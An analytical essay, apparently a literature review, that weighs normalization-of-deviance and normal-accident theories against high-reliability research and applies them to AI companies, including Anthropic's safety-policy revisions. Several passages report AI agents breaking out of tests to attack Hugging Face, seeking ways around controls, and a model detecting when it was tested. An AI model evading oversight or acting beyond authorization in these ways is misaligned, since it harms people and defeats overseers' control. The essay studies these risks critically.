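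The Challenger case is the strongest of the three. Engineers had found erosion of the rubber seals in the booster rockets on 14 of the previous 24 missions, including nine of the last ten, according to *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023). NASA classed the seals as a part whose failure would probably destroy the shuttle or kill the crew, but repeatedly waived the resulting launch restriction. On the night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol objected to launching in the freezing temperatures that were forecast. They had too little data to know whether the seals worked below 12 °C, and managers asked them to prove that the cold was dangerous.

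Barkett and colleagues go too far in calling it "logically invalid" to infer safety from the absence of disaster. The shuttle's 24 safe flights were some evidence of safety, but weak evidence, because a shuttle with a nearly 12 per cent chance of exploding on each flight would still complete 24 in a row about one time in 20. The flights were even weaker evidence about the safety of a launch in freezing weather.

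Barkett and colleagues argue that operators at Three Mile Island had got used to working around minor faults without reporting them, so daily practice no longer matched the written procedures. They call this reading complementary to Perrow's. But Perrow says the operators made things worse by following their training, which is hardly deviance. If he is right about that, stricter obedience to the rules would not have helped.

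The 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 followed Boeing's decision to compete with Airbus by fitting larger engines to an old design instead of building a new aircraft. Boeing also added software that pushed the nose down in certain conditions, and during development it gave the software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the FAA, and a congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers. This case is the closest parallel to AI companies that test and approve their own models.

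### Evidence from failures only

Barkett and colleagues write that the four mechanisms "reliably appear" across cases of normalized deviance, but all three cases they studied ended in disaster. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and organizations that have avoided disaster do not release such records. They also acknowledge that the cases show how drift works, "not how often" it ends in failure.

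This concession weakens their argument more than they acknowledge. Barkett and colleagues study only organizations that had accidents, and the Berkeley group studied only organizations that had not, so neither can compare the two. If 95 per cent of companies in hazardous industries were under production pressure, three disasters picked at random would all involve it 86 per cent of the time, even if it had caused none of them. Boeing's history provides part of the missing comparison. Barkett and colleagues say that the trust between Boeing and the FAA grew out of decades of generally successful collaboration, so a close relationship with the regulator also preceded many years of safe aircraft.

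They are also inconsistent about how often the mechanisms occur together. They attribute the drift in all three cases to all four mechanisms, but then write that mechanisms which "appeared singly" in the past appear together in AI companies. If the second statement is right, none of the cases shows what happens when all four operate at once. They claim that in every case somebody raised concerns through proper channels and was overruled, but their account of Three Mile Island describes no such person, only information that never reached anyone who could have acted on it.

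For wider support, they cite the review by Sedlar and colleagues, which they say found consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector it examined. The reviewers searched four academic databases in 2021 for "normalization of deviance", "risk normalization" and close variants, and excluded papers that mentioned neither idea. Researchers who investigated an accident and found no sign of normalization would have had little reason to mention it, so their papers were unlikely to be included, and the agreement among the 33 papers that were included is unsurprising.

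Sedlar and colleagues say they used no tool to assess the quality of the papers because most are conceptual or rely on accident reports and case studies. One person did all the coding. The review covers 33 papers, but their counts of 21 with secondary data and 13 others add up to 34. Fourteen of the papers are about health care and only one is about nuclear power, and the reviewers class that one as conceptual. They call their model "preliminary and untested".

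The review also identifies seven components of normalization, which only partly match the four mechanisms. They include production pressure and a lack of negative consequences, which resembles false assurance. Structural secrecy and the erosion of oversight are not among the seven, although the reviewers mention structural secrecy in hospitals, and one paper in the review examines the role of research ethics committees in a failed drug trial.

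Many of the papers concern workers who break rules, such as clinicians who disconnect monitors before patients fully wake from anaesthesia, or firefighters who skip safety checks. Barkett and colleagues claim that normalization operates "through rule-following rather than rule-breaking". A clinician's shortcut is poor evidence for that claim because nobody approved it. NASA's formal waivers would be better evidence, but the reviewers excluded papers that discussed only the space shuttle.

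Some of the review's most useful evidence comes from a study outside the 33 papers. Robin Dillon and colleagues tracked the anomalies that NASA staff reported before and after each shuttle disaster. Reports fell as successful missions accumulated, and the researchers thought this was because staff had stopped reporting familiar problems rather than because engineers had fixed them. An AI company could count the anomalies reported in its test records, then check how many of the problems that staff had stopped reporting were still there.

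### How well the mechanisms fit AI companies

Few people would doubt that AI companies are under production pressure, but Barkett and colleagues make the stronger claim that the burden of proof has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to what happened at NASA. Three of the four works they cite for this, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a mathematical model of an AI race, date from 2014 to 2018 and cannot show how companies decide on releases today.

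A shift also needs a starting point, and AI companies had no established standard like NASA's earlier requirement that engineers show a flight was safe. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that industry practice becomes the baseline in a new field. Yet they call the erosion of oversight "perhaps the most advanced" of the four mechanisms while describing AI governance as "embryonic", and oversight cannot erode before it exists. In Europe it is growing, as the Commission can now enforce its rules. AI companies largely certify themselves, as Boeing did, but a regulator that was never strong may need different remedies from one that has grown too friendly with industry.

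Barkett and colleagues take their evidence of structural secrecy mainly from safety researchers who resigned in protest. These researchers saw decisions that outsiders could not, but staff who thought their concerns got a fair hearing have less reason to speak publicly. The three whom the paper names as sources for future research, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, all left OpenAI. As an example of false assurance, the paper cites the attack on Hugging Face, which shows that agents can escape a test but not that earlier successes had made staff complacent.

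The recommendations are better than the evidence for the theory behind them. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to report outside the chain of managers with deadlines to meet, and to have the power to stop a release. Managers would answer formal objections in writing. Companies would not fund the outside evaluators who assess them, and staff could report problems anonymously and without blame, as pilots do. A company would need new evidence of safety before each stage of a release, so that waiting is the default.

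The 737 MAX case directly supports outside evaluation. However, separating safety staff from everyone else may have a drawback, as British risk managers told Ashby and colleagues.

In their limitations section, Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no "smoking gun", because the full record of a drift exists only after the failure. They write that conditions at AI companies are consistent with normalization, but that "consistency is not proof". Resignations and revised safety policies are also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions. They add that faults in AI are harder to see and measure than an eroded seal, and that AI companies are far more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were. They also acknowledge that their paper treats companies and states too much alike.

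Barkett and colleagues treat two of these limits as support for their argument. They argue that faults nobody can see are worse because nobody can correct them, and that awareness does not prevent drift if the organization stays the same. Both points may be right. But if visible, invisible and well-publicized warnings all count as signs of drift, the theory needs some observation that would count against it, and they propose one.

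### Learning or drift at Anthropic

A company that is learning should revise its safety policy when it gets new information about safety, whereas a drifting company should revise it in response to competitors. Barkett and colleagues also predict that drift would make the wording more permissive and entrench provisions about competitors, while learning would qualify or strengthen the danger thresholds. They leave the test to future researchers. Anthropic publishes its policy's version history, which makes a first attempt possible:

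| Version | Some of the changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Adds a threshold for models that speed up AI research; extends the interval between full evaluations from three months to six | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | Tighter |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stops requiring protection against sophisticated or state-compromised insiders under one security standard | Looser |
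| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the unconditional pledge to pause; adds regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Looser on halting, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside review and approve the reviewers | Tighter |

The February 2026 revision matters most. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level.

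Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change when it announced the new version. It had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Anthropic said that governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. It also said that one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards later models would need, citing as an example a RAND report which says that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

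Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also describes a "collective action problem". If one company paused while others with weaker protections carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It still promises to delay a model that could dramatically speed up research if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot make a strong case for safety. That delay would last only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it cannot match.

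The case for learning is based on the thresholds. Anthropic learned something about testing after 2023, and it says it applied the stricter safeguards in unclear cases. It does not say that a competitor's release prompted the change. A company that only wanted to escape scrutiny also probably would not have added risk reports every three to six months or given the trust more say over who reviews them.

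The case for drift is that the policy became more permissive where keeping a promise would be most burdensome, and gained an appendix about competitors, much as Barkett and colleagues predicted. Ambiguous test results could justify more caution as easily as less. The ambiguity explains why Anthropic found it hard to persuade others, but not why it should drop its own pledge. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on most risk reports, an arrangement close to the one Barkett and colleagues warn against. The board and the trust must also approve if the decision relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

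A deliberate trade-off fits Anthropic's own account better than either reading does. NASA's staff came to accept the damaged seals, but Anthropic still recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry and says only that it cannot commit to following them alone. It also promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. Its managers are openly weighing one danger against another, which is closer to calculation than to normalization, even if they have calculated wrongly.

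The smaller change of May 2025 may fit the drift explanation better. Anthropic relaxed the security standard in the same month that it began applying the standard's safeguards to its models, and it called the revision minor. Normalization happens through small steps like this. But a company also learns what a standard involves by preparing to meet it, so the timing fits both explanations.

Dates alone will rarely show whether a revision was a response to a competitor's release. A later changelog from Anthropic lists eight revisions between October 2024 and July 2026. If competitors released an important model once a month on average, at random times, about 63 per cent of all dates would fall within a month after a release. Even if Anthropic ignored its competitors, there would be about a 39 per cent chance that six or more of the eight revisions fell within a month after a release.

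Anthropic's future behavior is a better test. If its competitors adopt strong safeguards and Anthropic then restores strict commitments, its explanation will look right. If it instead finds new reasons to keep the looser ones, drift will look more likely. Researchers could also compare successive risk reports. If Anthropic treats a test result as serious in one report and accepts the same result in a later one, without new safeguards or evidence, that would be normalization in Vaughan's sense.

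The revision may also have weakened one source of pressure inside Anthropic to work on safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who helped develop such policies, lists "forcing functions" as the policies' first goal, meaning that the policies should make companies work urgently on safeguards. A pledge to pause does this because missing the deadline would mean an expensive pause. Anthropic now sets public targets and promises to grade its progress, but missing a target does not stop a release.

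### Safe parts in an unsafe system

Kroll and colleagues worry less about gradual drift than about AI companies treating good test scores as evidence of safety, although a model can meet its specification and still do harm in use. The AUC in their title stands for "area under the curve", a common score for a model's performance. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book, which argued that the car industry similarly misjudged safety by blaming drivers and roads for crashes and ignoring the design of its cars.

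One of their examples is an algorithm used in the United States to allocate care to high-risk patients. It used past health costs to estimate how ill people were. Black patients had lower costs than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not foresee that using costs to measure illness would produce it.

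The paper lists six recurring failings: underestimating risk, rewarding the wrong things, constantly rushing, hiding bad news, assuming that safe parts make a safe whole, and pushing responsibility onto operators. Silicon Valley Bank is an example of hiding bad news. Its risk department found in a test that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. An AI company would repeat the mistake if it made a safety test easier because its model had failed.

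Kroll and colleagues apply their warning about treating safety culture as an instrument to specific practices. A company can appoint an official critic, but in experiments, devil's advocates had limited effect when their dissent was not authentic or colleagues saw it as a formality. Large amounts of irrelevant documentation can be worse than none. Even a disaster rehearsal becomes a hazard if people conclude that it has solved the problem.

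Kroll and colleagues are similarly careful about HROs, writing that strong safety performance can "sometimes be sustained" despite unreliable technical parts. A single genuine example would make this true, so it is much easier to defend than the claim by Hendrycks and his co-authors that organizations with a strong safety culture can avoid catastrophes, but a manager can't use it to estimate the odds. They do not mention how the Berkeley group chose its cases, and later they state without qualification that HROs counter the slow build-up to disaster through their preoccupation with failure.

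Their most practical example comes from the software industry, where engineers set an "error budget" for each service. A service that promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it exceeds the budget, the company delays new features. Leaders can often override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues think the budget works because leaders agree to the delay in advance.

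An AI company could set such a budget for unauthorized network access during tests, or for alerts that staff fail to investigate, but not for catastrophes, which should never happen. The Anthropic case also exposes a weakness in advance commitments. A company can revise a promise before it becomes burdensome to keep, so it matters how hard the promise is to change.

### Were the hazards known beforehand?

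Kroll and colleagues call it a "common misconception" that disasters such as Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the Challenger were freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions. They write that the hazards were "well-known beforehand". Yet they cite Perrow for the view that failure is a "normal" behaviour of a system, which designers would probably have removed if they had foreseen it, and that failures can arise from unforeseen interactions between parts that work correctly. Perrow would agree with them about Chernobyl and the Challenger, but not about Three Mile Island, on which he built his theory.

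The two claims can both be true if knowledge was scattered. Kroll and colleagues note that some people across NASA's many teams and contractors knew about the seals. An engineer can know about a hazard that surprises the manager who approves the launch. But the remedies differ. A known hazard requires somebody with the power to act on it. Nobody can object to a danger that nobody has noticed, so guarding against unforeseen interactions requires a simpler design or more slack.

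Hindsight also makes it easy to say that a hazard was known. If engineers have flagged 500 serious hazards and one of them destroys the spacecraft, investigators will find a document about it, but they will also find documents about the 499 that did no harm. To prove negligence, they need to show that this hazard stood out at the time. Damage on nine of the last ten flights is a good reason to think that the shuttle's seals stood out, but investigators have to make that case separately for each disaster.

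*Unsafe at any AUC* reports, unusually for an AI paper, that Perrow and the HRO researchers disagree about whether extra controls prevent accidents or just add complexity. Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson, who argues that a control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. Analysts using her method, STAMP, map who or what controls each part of a system and what information those controllers get back, then look for ways the system could reach a dangerous state. At an AI company, an analyst might ask who can stop a test, what they can see of it, and how quickly.

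They ask whether the method needs changing for systems that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following written procedures, and they do not claim that it already works for AI. They also warn that the more detailed an analysis is, the more likely people are to treat a pass as proof that the system is safe.

### Risk "from AI"

Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" that treat AI as a disaster in itself, and questions about risks from hypothetical future inventions. They think such questions distract from how risk arises when parts of real systems interact. They also say that people worried about existential risk ignore the lessons of safety science. That isn't true of all of them, since Critch and Krueger, and Hendrycks and his co-authors, wrote about human extinction and drew on accident research.

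The objection about distraction is stronger. Nobody can judge how dangerous a model is without knowing what it can access, who monitors it and what people use it for. But an AI agent that acts without authorization is itself a hazard, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the month the paper came out. Unlike a faulty valve, such an agent can search for ways around the controls.

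System safety can account for this kind of hazard. Kroll and colleagues already include people in the system and call them "often the most hazardous components". Like people, an AI agent can make choices that defeat a control, so an analyst could list what the agent can do, what limits it, and what would happen if it worked against those limits.

Kroll and colleagues could correctly reply that the attack also required weak isolation and staff who let the tests continue, which is a good reason to study the whole system. But a company choosing between two models for the same test would still want to know which is more likely to attack somebody. Barkett and colleagues avoid this problem because they accept both organizational risk and the risk from capable models.

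### Which limits each paper admits

| Possible limit | Barkett and colleagues | Kroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The cases are mostly known failures | Admit that the cases do not show how often drift ends in failure | Do not discuss it |
| A quiet period does not prove safety | Say so, and criticize companies that assume otherwise | Say so, and call this "epistemic blindness" |
| AI differs from older technologies | Say that its faults are harder to see and its developers more aware of risk | Ask whether STAMP suits AI, but argue that AI is not exceptional |
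| HRO research has weak evidence | Do not rely on HRO research | Say "sometimes" and report the dispute with Perrow, but not how researchers chose their cases |
| Nobody has tested the argument on AI companies | Admit it and propose tests | Call for research, but say that existing studies "validate" their lessons |

Kroll and colleagues are too confident on the last point. The studies they cite found, among other things, that AI practitioners struggle with safety tools and feel that incentives and company structures hinder their work. These findings are evidence that the obstacles exist, but not that removing them would prevent accidents. Kroll and colleagues are also too generous to other industries. They write that finance, like aviation and nuclear power, was transformed when it recognized that its survival depended on safe practices, yet they also cite the 2008 financial crisis and Silicon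 Valley Bank as examples of failure.

Barkett and colleagues overstate their case too when they conclude that Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX "confirmed" that the dynamic generalizes across industries. But they say what evidence would count against their account of AI companies, whereas Kroll and colleagues name no finding that would lead them to drop any of their six lessons.

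## The case for halting and the case for continuing with safeguards

Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to have the power to stop a release, but they do not ask whether companies should stop building more capable AI altogether. Perrow asked that question about older technologies. He based his answers on his accident theory, how much harm an accident could do, and how well people could manage without the technology.

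### Perrow's advice on dangerous technologies

In the last chapter of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow weighed each technology's potential for catastrophe against the cost of the alternatives. He ended up with three groups:

| Advice | Some of Perrow's examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | Nuclear weapons, nuclear power | The risks outweigh any reasonable benefit |
| Restrict | Marine transport, recombinant DNA | Society needs the technology or expects a lot from it, but runs more risk than it has to |
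| Tolerate and improve | Chemical plants, aircraft, mining | Operators already correct some of their mistakes, and modest efforts would make the technology safer |

Perrow's idea of high risk includes danger to bystanders and future generations as well as to operators and passengers, according to a university course's *Book Review* of his book. He applied it to enterprises that could kill hundreds of people at once.

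Perrow put chemical plants and aircraft in the same quadrant of his grid as nuclear plants, but he would have kept the first two and abandoned nuclear power. Someone who accepts everything he wrote about accidents could therefore put frontier AI in any of the three groups.

Perrow still held this view after the Fukushima accident. Perrow (2011) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that good regulation, attention to warnings and careful emergency plans cannot eliminate the possibility of catastrophe, so people should ask whether some industrial systems ought to exist. In the abstract, he wrote that "regulation, design, training, and mindfulness" can always prevent more accidents. Mindfulness is Weick and Sutcliffe's word for the attitude they admired in high-reliability organizations. Perrow seems to have accepted that such habits help, and denied only that they could make the most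 dangerous technologies acceptable.

The case for halting a technology depends heavily on the alternatives, as Perrow's verdict on nuclear power shows. A country that closes its reactors may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people every day even without an accident. A *Book Review* of *Safe Enough?*, a history of nuclear power and accident risk, quotes David Okrent, a former adviser on reactor safety, making a related point about spending: "If you're not [pursuing safety] cost-effectively, you're killing people." If AI brings anything like the benefits its developers expect, Perrow's method might place it with recombinant DNA, which he wanted to restrict, rather than with nuclear weapons.

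### The argument for halting

To get from Perrow's theory to a halt, somebody would have to defend five premises:

1. Frontier AI is interactively complex.
2. It is tightly coupled.
3. Systems with both properties have accidents that no precaution can rule out.
4. Some of those accidents would be catastrophic.
5. People can bear to do without more capable AI.

Maas defended the claims about complexity and coupling in 2018, but he recommended changing how companies build and use AI, not stopping them.

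The claim about complexity is strong for large groups of agents. OpenAI's agents turned a service for supplying software into a message board, which nobody had planned. But a model that answers one question at a time, without tools or access to other systems, has few ways to cause unexpected effects. Much of the complexity comes from what a company connects the model to. Nobody has measured this complexity for AI as Wolf did for refineries, so the only evidence for the claim is examples.

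Coupling varies even more. An agent that trades shares may act before anyone can intervene, while a finished model can sit on a server for months as its developers test it. Engineers can also loosen coupling deliberately, as they did in air traffic control. They could make agents wait for human approval, limit how fast the agents work, or disconnect them from the internet. If design can add slack, the danger is not a fixed property of AI. The weakness of this reply is that customers pay for agents that work quickly and connect to many other systems, so a company that adds delays will be under pressure to remove them.

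Development itself may also be getting more tightly coupled. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warns that AI is starting to build its own successors and that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He does not describe this as coupling, but if each model quickly produces the next, developers have less time to find a fault before later models inherit it.

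Calling accidents inevitable does not say how often they will happen. Suppose five companies each run the same annual risk of causing a catastrophe, independently of each other and of earlier years:

| Annual risk at each company | Chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 years | Average wait for the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 20 years |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 200 years |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 20,000 years |

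A catastrophe is inevitable in every row if the companies continue for long enough. Most people would want to halt at the rate in the top row, and many would accept the rate in the bottom row in return for large benefits. No one can use normal accident theory to determine which row describes AI.

A supporter of halting could answer that companies have no right to risk other people's lives when nobody knows how large the risk is. The dispute is then about who has to prove what, and Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) describe two opposing views in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Luca Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, such as a randomized trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to prove that their models are safe, ideally by showing that they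 understand how a model reaches its conclusions. Miotti and Wasil admit that developers cannot do this yet. A regulator who insisted on that ideal would in effect impose a halt, while one who waited for a convincing trial might let a dangerous model through.

The argument that accidents could become catastrophes also needs evidence from outside the theory. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did very little economic damage, as Amodei acknowledges. He fears that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That depends on how fast the agents improve compared with the people and software defending against them. Perrow's theory explains how small failures combine in a complex system, but it does not estimate what AI agents will be able to do next year.

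The last premise is easier to accept if "doing without" means keeping the models people already have. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, everyone could still use ChatGPT or Claude. She thinks today's models alone could transform science and medicine. But a halt would delay the benefits of better models. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

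An invented example shows what the two sides would need to estimate. Suppose a year's delay causes a million deaths by slowing medical progress, and the catastrophe would kill 100 million people. The delay saves lives on average only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the threshold falls to 0.0125 percentage points. People who disagree about the worst case can therefore disagree about halting even if they agree about complexity and coupling.

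The argument assumes that a halt removes the danger. If one company stops while its competitors continue, that company bears much of the loss and the risk may hardly fall. The five premises therefore support, at best, an agreement among all the leading developers to halt.

### The argument for continuing

The opposing argument needs only three premises:

1. Some organizations have run hazardous technology safely for long periods.
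2. Their practices explain their safety records.
3. AI companies can adopt those practices in time.

Perrow was already arguing against something like the case for continuing with safeguards after Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, he described a general belief that better training, equipment or design can prevent accidents, and that safety systems can contain any that still happen. The industry had responded to the accident with new training and improved equipment, which he called useful but minor steps.

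Airlines are probably the best support for the claim about safety records, because they have made enough flights for an accident rate to be meaningful. The aircraft carriers are weaker support, since landing on them has a relatively high accident rate. The claim is about particular organizations using particular machines. A crew with an excellent record on one aircraft still has to train before flying another, and AI companies replace their models every few months.

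The Berkeley researchers had no comparison group, so they could not show that the organizations' practices explained their safety records. The organizations also had advantages that an AI company cannot copy by changing its habits. Their staff understood the technology almost completely. They could also afford spare staff and extra checks, because the Navy and the FAA do not have to earn a profit and Diablo Canyon belonged to a regulated utility that did not have to compete for most of its customers.

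Leading AI companies have plenty of money but are short of time and of knowledge about their models. They can sometimes gain time by pausing. The Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic later disclosed a training delay of its own, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But occasional pauses are less useful than permanent slack. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier's crew can send an aircraft elsewhere on any day that something looks wrong, without worrying about falling behind a competitor.

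Whether companies can change in time depends on how fast an organization can change its habits and how fast the danger grows, and nobody knows either rate well. If Amodei is right about the next 6 to 12 months, an AI company would change too late even if it took only three years, a third of the time that Genesis Health System reported. The argument for continuing therefore becomes an argument for slowing down, unless companies already have the practices they need.

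Amodei (2026) reached roughly that position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, which rejects the idea that building AI carries "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He thinks the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, and that careful training, tests and safeguards can make it "very small", though never zero. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because of AI's benefits, and because he believes companies can build AI safely.

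This view is closer to Perrow's than it seems. Perrow also thought the probability of an accident could be changed, since he wanted some industries to redesign their technology, and Amodei accepts that some risk will remain. They disagree about whether that risk could be small enough to accept, and "very small" is no more precise than "inevitable". In the table of five companies, an annual risk of 0.1 per cent looks very small for one company, but across all five it gives nearly a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe over two decades.

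The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence theory of alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, and that careless developers could make the risks much worse. But he finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build much more powerful AI safely. His criticism resembles the criticism of HRO research, since both concern a missing link between good practices and the absence of catastrophe, but he does not make the comparison himself.

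Amodei does offer some evidence for a different claim, that one company's good practices spread to its competitors. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. OpenAI has also matched Anthropic's promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company. But Amodei would need separate evidence that the practices prevent accidents, because an ineffective practice could spread in the same way.

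### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Some proposals combine safeguards with a power to halt development. Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work for the Existential Risk Observatory, recommend a treaty covering any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The treaty is called conditional because developers could continue unless the network ordered a pause.

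Scholefield and colleagues include safety culture in the governance audit. Auditors could review how a developer assesses risks and prepares for emergencies, or judge whether it has a strong safety culture. They take their definition of safety culture from the IAEA and also cite Manheim. They describe the IAEA's review visits to nuclear sites and argue for copying the practice because other high-risk industries use it, but they do not examine how well the visits predict or prevent accidents.

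They are much more sceptical about tests of AI models. They explain that small changes to a prompt can greatly change a result, that nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability, and that the UK's AI institute does not think tests can certify a system as safe. They give no such warnings about culture assessments, although an assessor who interviews nervous employees faces similar problems.

One proposal is to combine evidence about models, security and governance when deciding whether development may continue. A poor safety culture could then contribute to a pause even if the model did well in its tests. But a good culture might also help a developer get approval to continue with a doubtful model, a problem the EU code avoids. It would be safer to let a poor culture count against a developer without letting a good one make up for worrying test results.

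They discuss culture without mentioning Perrow, whose theory points to a problem with a conditional pause. The safety institutes can act only on a danger that somebody has found, so a developer with good staff, honest records and excellent security could pass all three audits shortly before a normal accident. Regulators who took Perrow seriously would also limit how fast agents can act and what they can connect to, whatever the auditors concluded.

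Thresholds based on computing power do not provide that kind of limit, because they measure how much computation went into training, which tends to increase with a model's abilities. The treaty would cover a huge model that its developer kept isolated but might not cover a thousand connected agents built on a smaller model, even though the agents are closer to what Perrow feared.

Other proposals in the review by Scholefield and colleagues would set stricter conditions, starting at very different amounts of computing power. Miotti and Wasil's restrictions would begin at 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and those of the campaign group PauseAI at 10<sup>25</sup>, ten thousand times as many. The EU's AI Act also uses 10<sup>25</sup>, but only to identify models that need extra precautions. Tolga Bilge would ban development above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a quarter of the level at which the Biden administration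 required developers only to report their work.

PauseAI would let development continue under some conditions. According to the review, the group wants an international safety agency and tests for dangerous abilities that would help determine which models developers could build or release. The group bases its argument on what models can do, not on complexity or coupling.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

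A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if it ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request for "technical and governance tools". According to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, the letter is a single sentence, and Amodei signed it.

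The letter is one sentence long, and its vagueness probably made it easier to sign. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is inevitable could support it, and so could someone who thinks good management will prevent one but wants to be able to slow development just in case. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI supported the idea on the grounds that AI might one day advance so fast that the world would have to pace it.

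Amodei went further in September, saying that companies should pace development without halting it, taking enough time to make their models safe while outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would use the time for "operational excellence", alignment, research into how models work, and testing.

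Operational excellence is the closest he comes to HRO research, and he cites neither that research nor Perrow when he explains why he wants to slow down. He models the embedded evaluators on bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The EU code also borrows from financial regulation. Yet his plan would put slack between one generation of AI and the next, as Perrow's theory recommends. He also warns against treating the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. These incidents could mean that the technology is hard to control, or that several companies made the same avoidable mistakes under the same pressure.

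Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions both possibilities, "autonomous behavior from an uncontrollable technology" and old-fashioned negligence. He sets aside the question of which is true because he is writing about whether the public will accept that AI is dangerous, and either explanation would persuade people of that. The answer matters a great deal to an accident researcher, because negligence is a reason to improve management, but if even competent managers cannot control the technology, that is a reason to restrict or abandon it.

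Other commentators look mostly to economics and arms control. Rodriguez argues that companies cannot slow down alone because competitors would take their customers and researchers. She adds that the main safety checks are failing. By her account, OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, the testers could not say whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, objects that a satellite can count missiles but nobody outside a data centre can see how fast AI is improving itself. Nathan Lambert similarly argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

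These documents either leave out the school that would count against their conclusion or mention neither school in the argument for it:

| Document | Conclusion | Main grounds | Treatment of the opposing school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrow, 2011 | Some technologies should not exist | Some accidents are inevitable | Accepts that training and "mindfulness" help, but not that they are enough |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audit developers and pause if necessary | Severe risks, and oversight in other industries | Perrow is absent from the case for culture audits |
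| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Prepare the means to slow down | None given | Mentions neither school |
| Amodei, September | Slow down without halting | AI that improves itself, and the Hugging Face attack | Mentions neither school in his reasons for pacing |
| Amodei, November | Continue under new laws | Good choices can make the risk very small | Perrow is absent from his reasons for continuing |
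| Rodriguez | Slow the race between companies | Competition and unreliable tests | HRO research is absent from her argument about competition and tests |

Unlike most writers in this debate, Perrow addresses the case for better management before rejecting it. Dietterich also presented the opposing view in 2018, summarizing Perrow before arguing that only highly reliable organizations should deploy risky AI.

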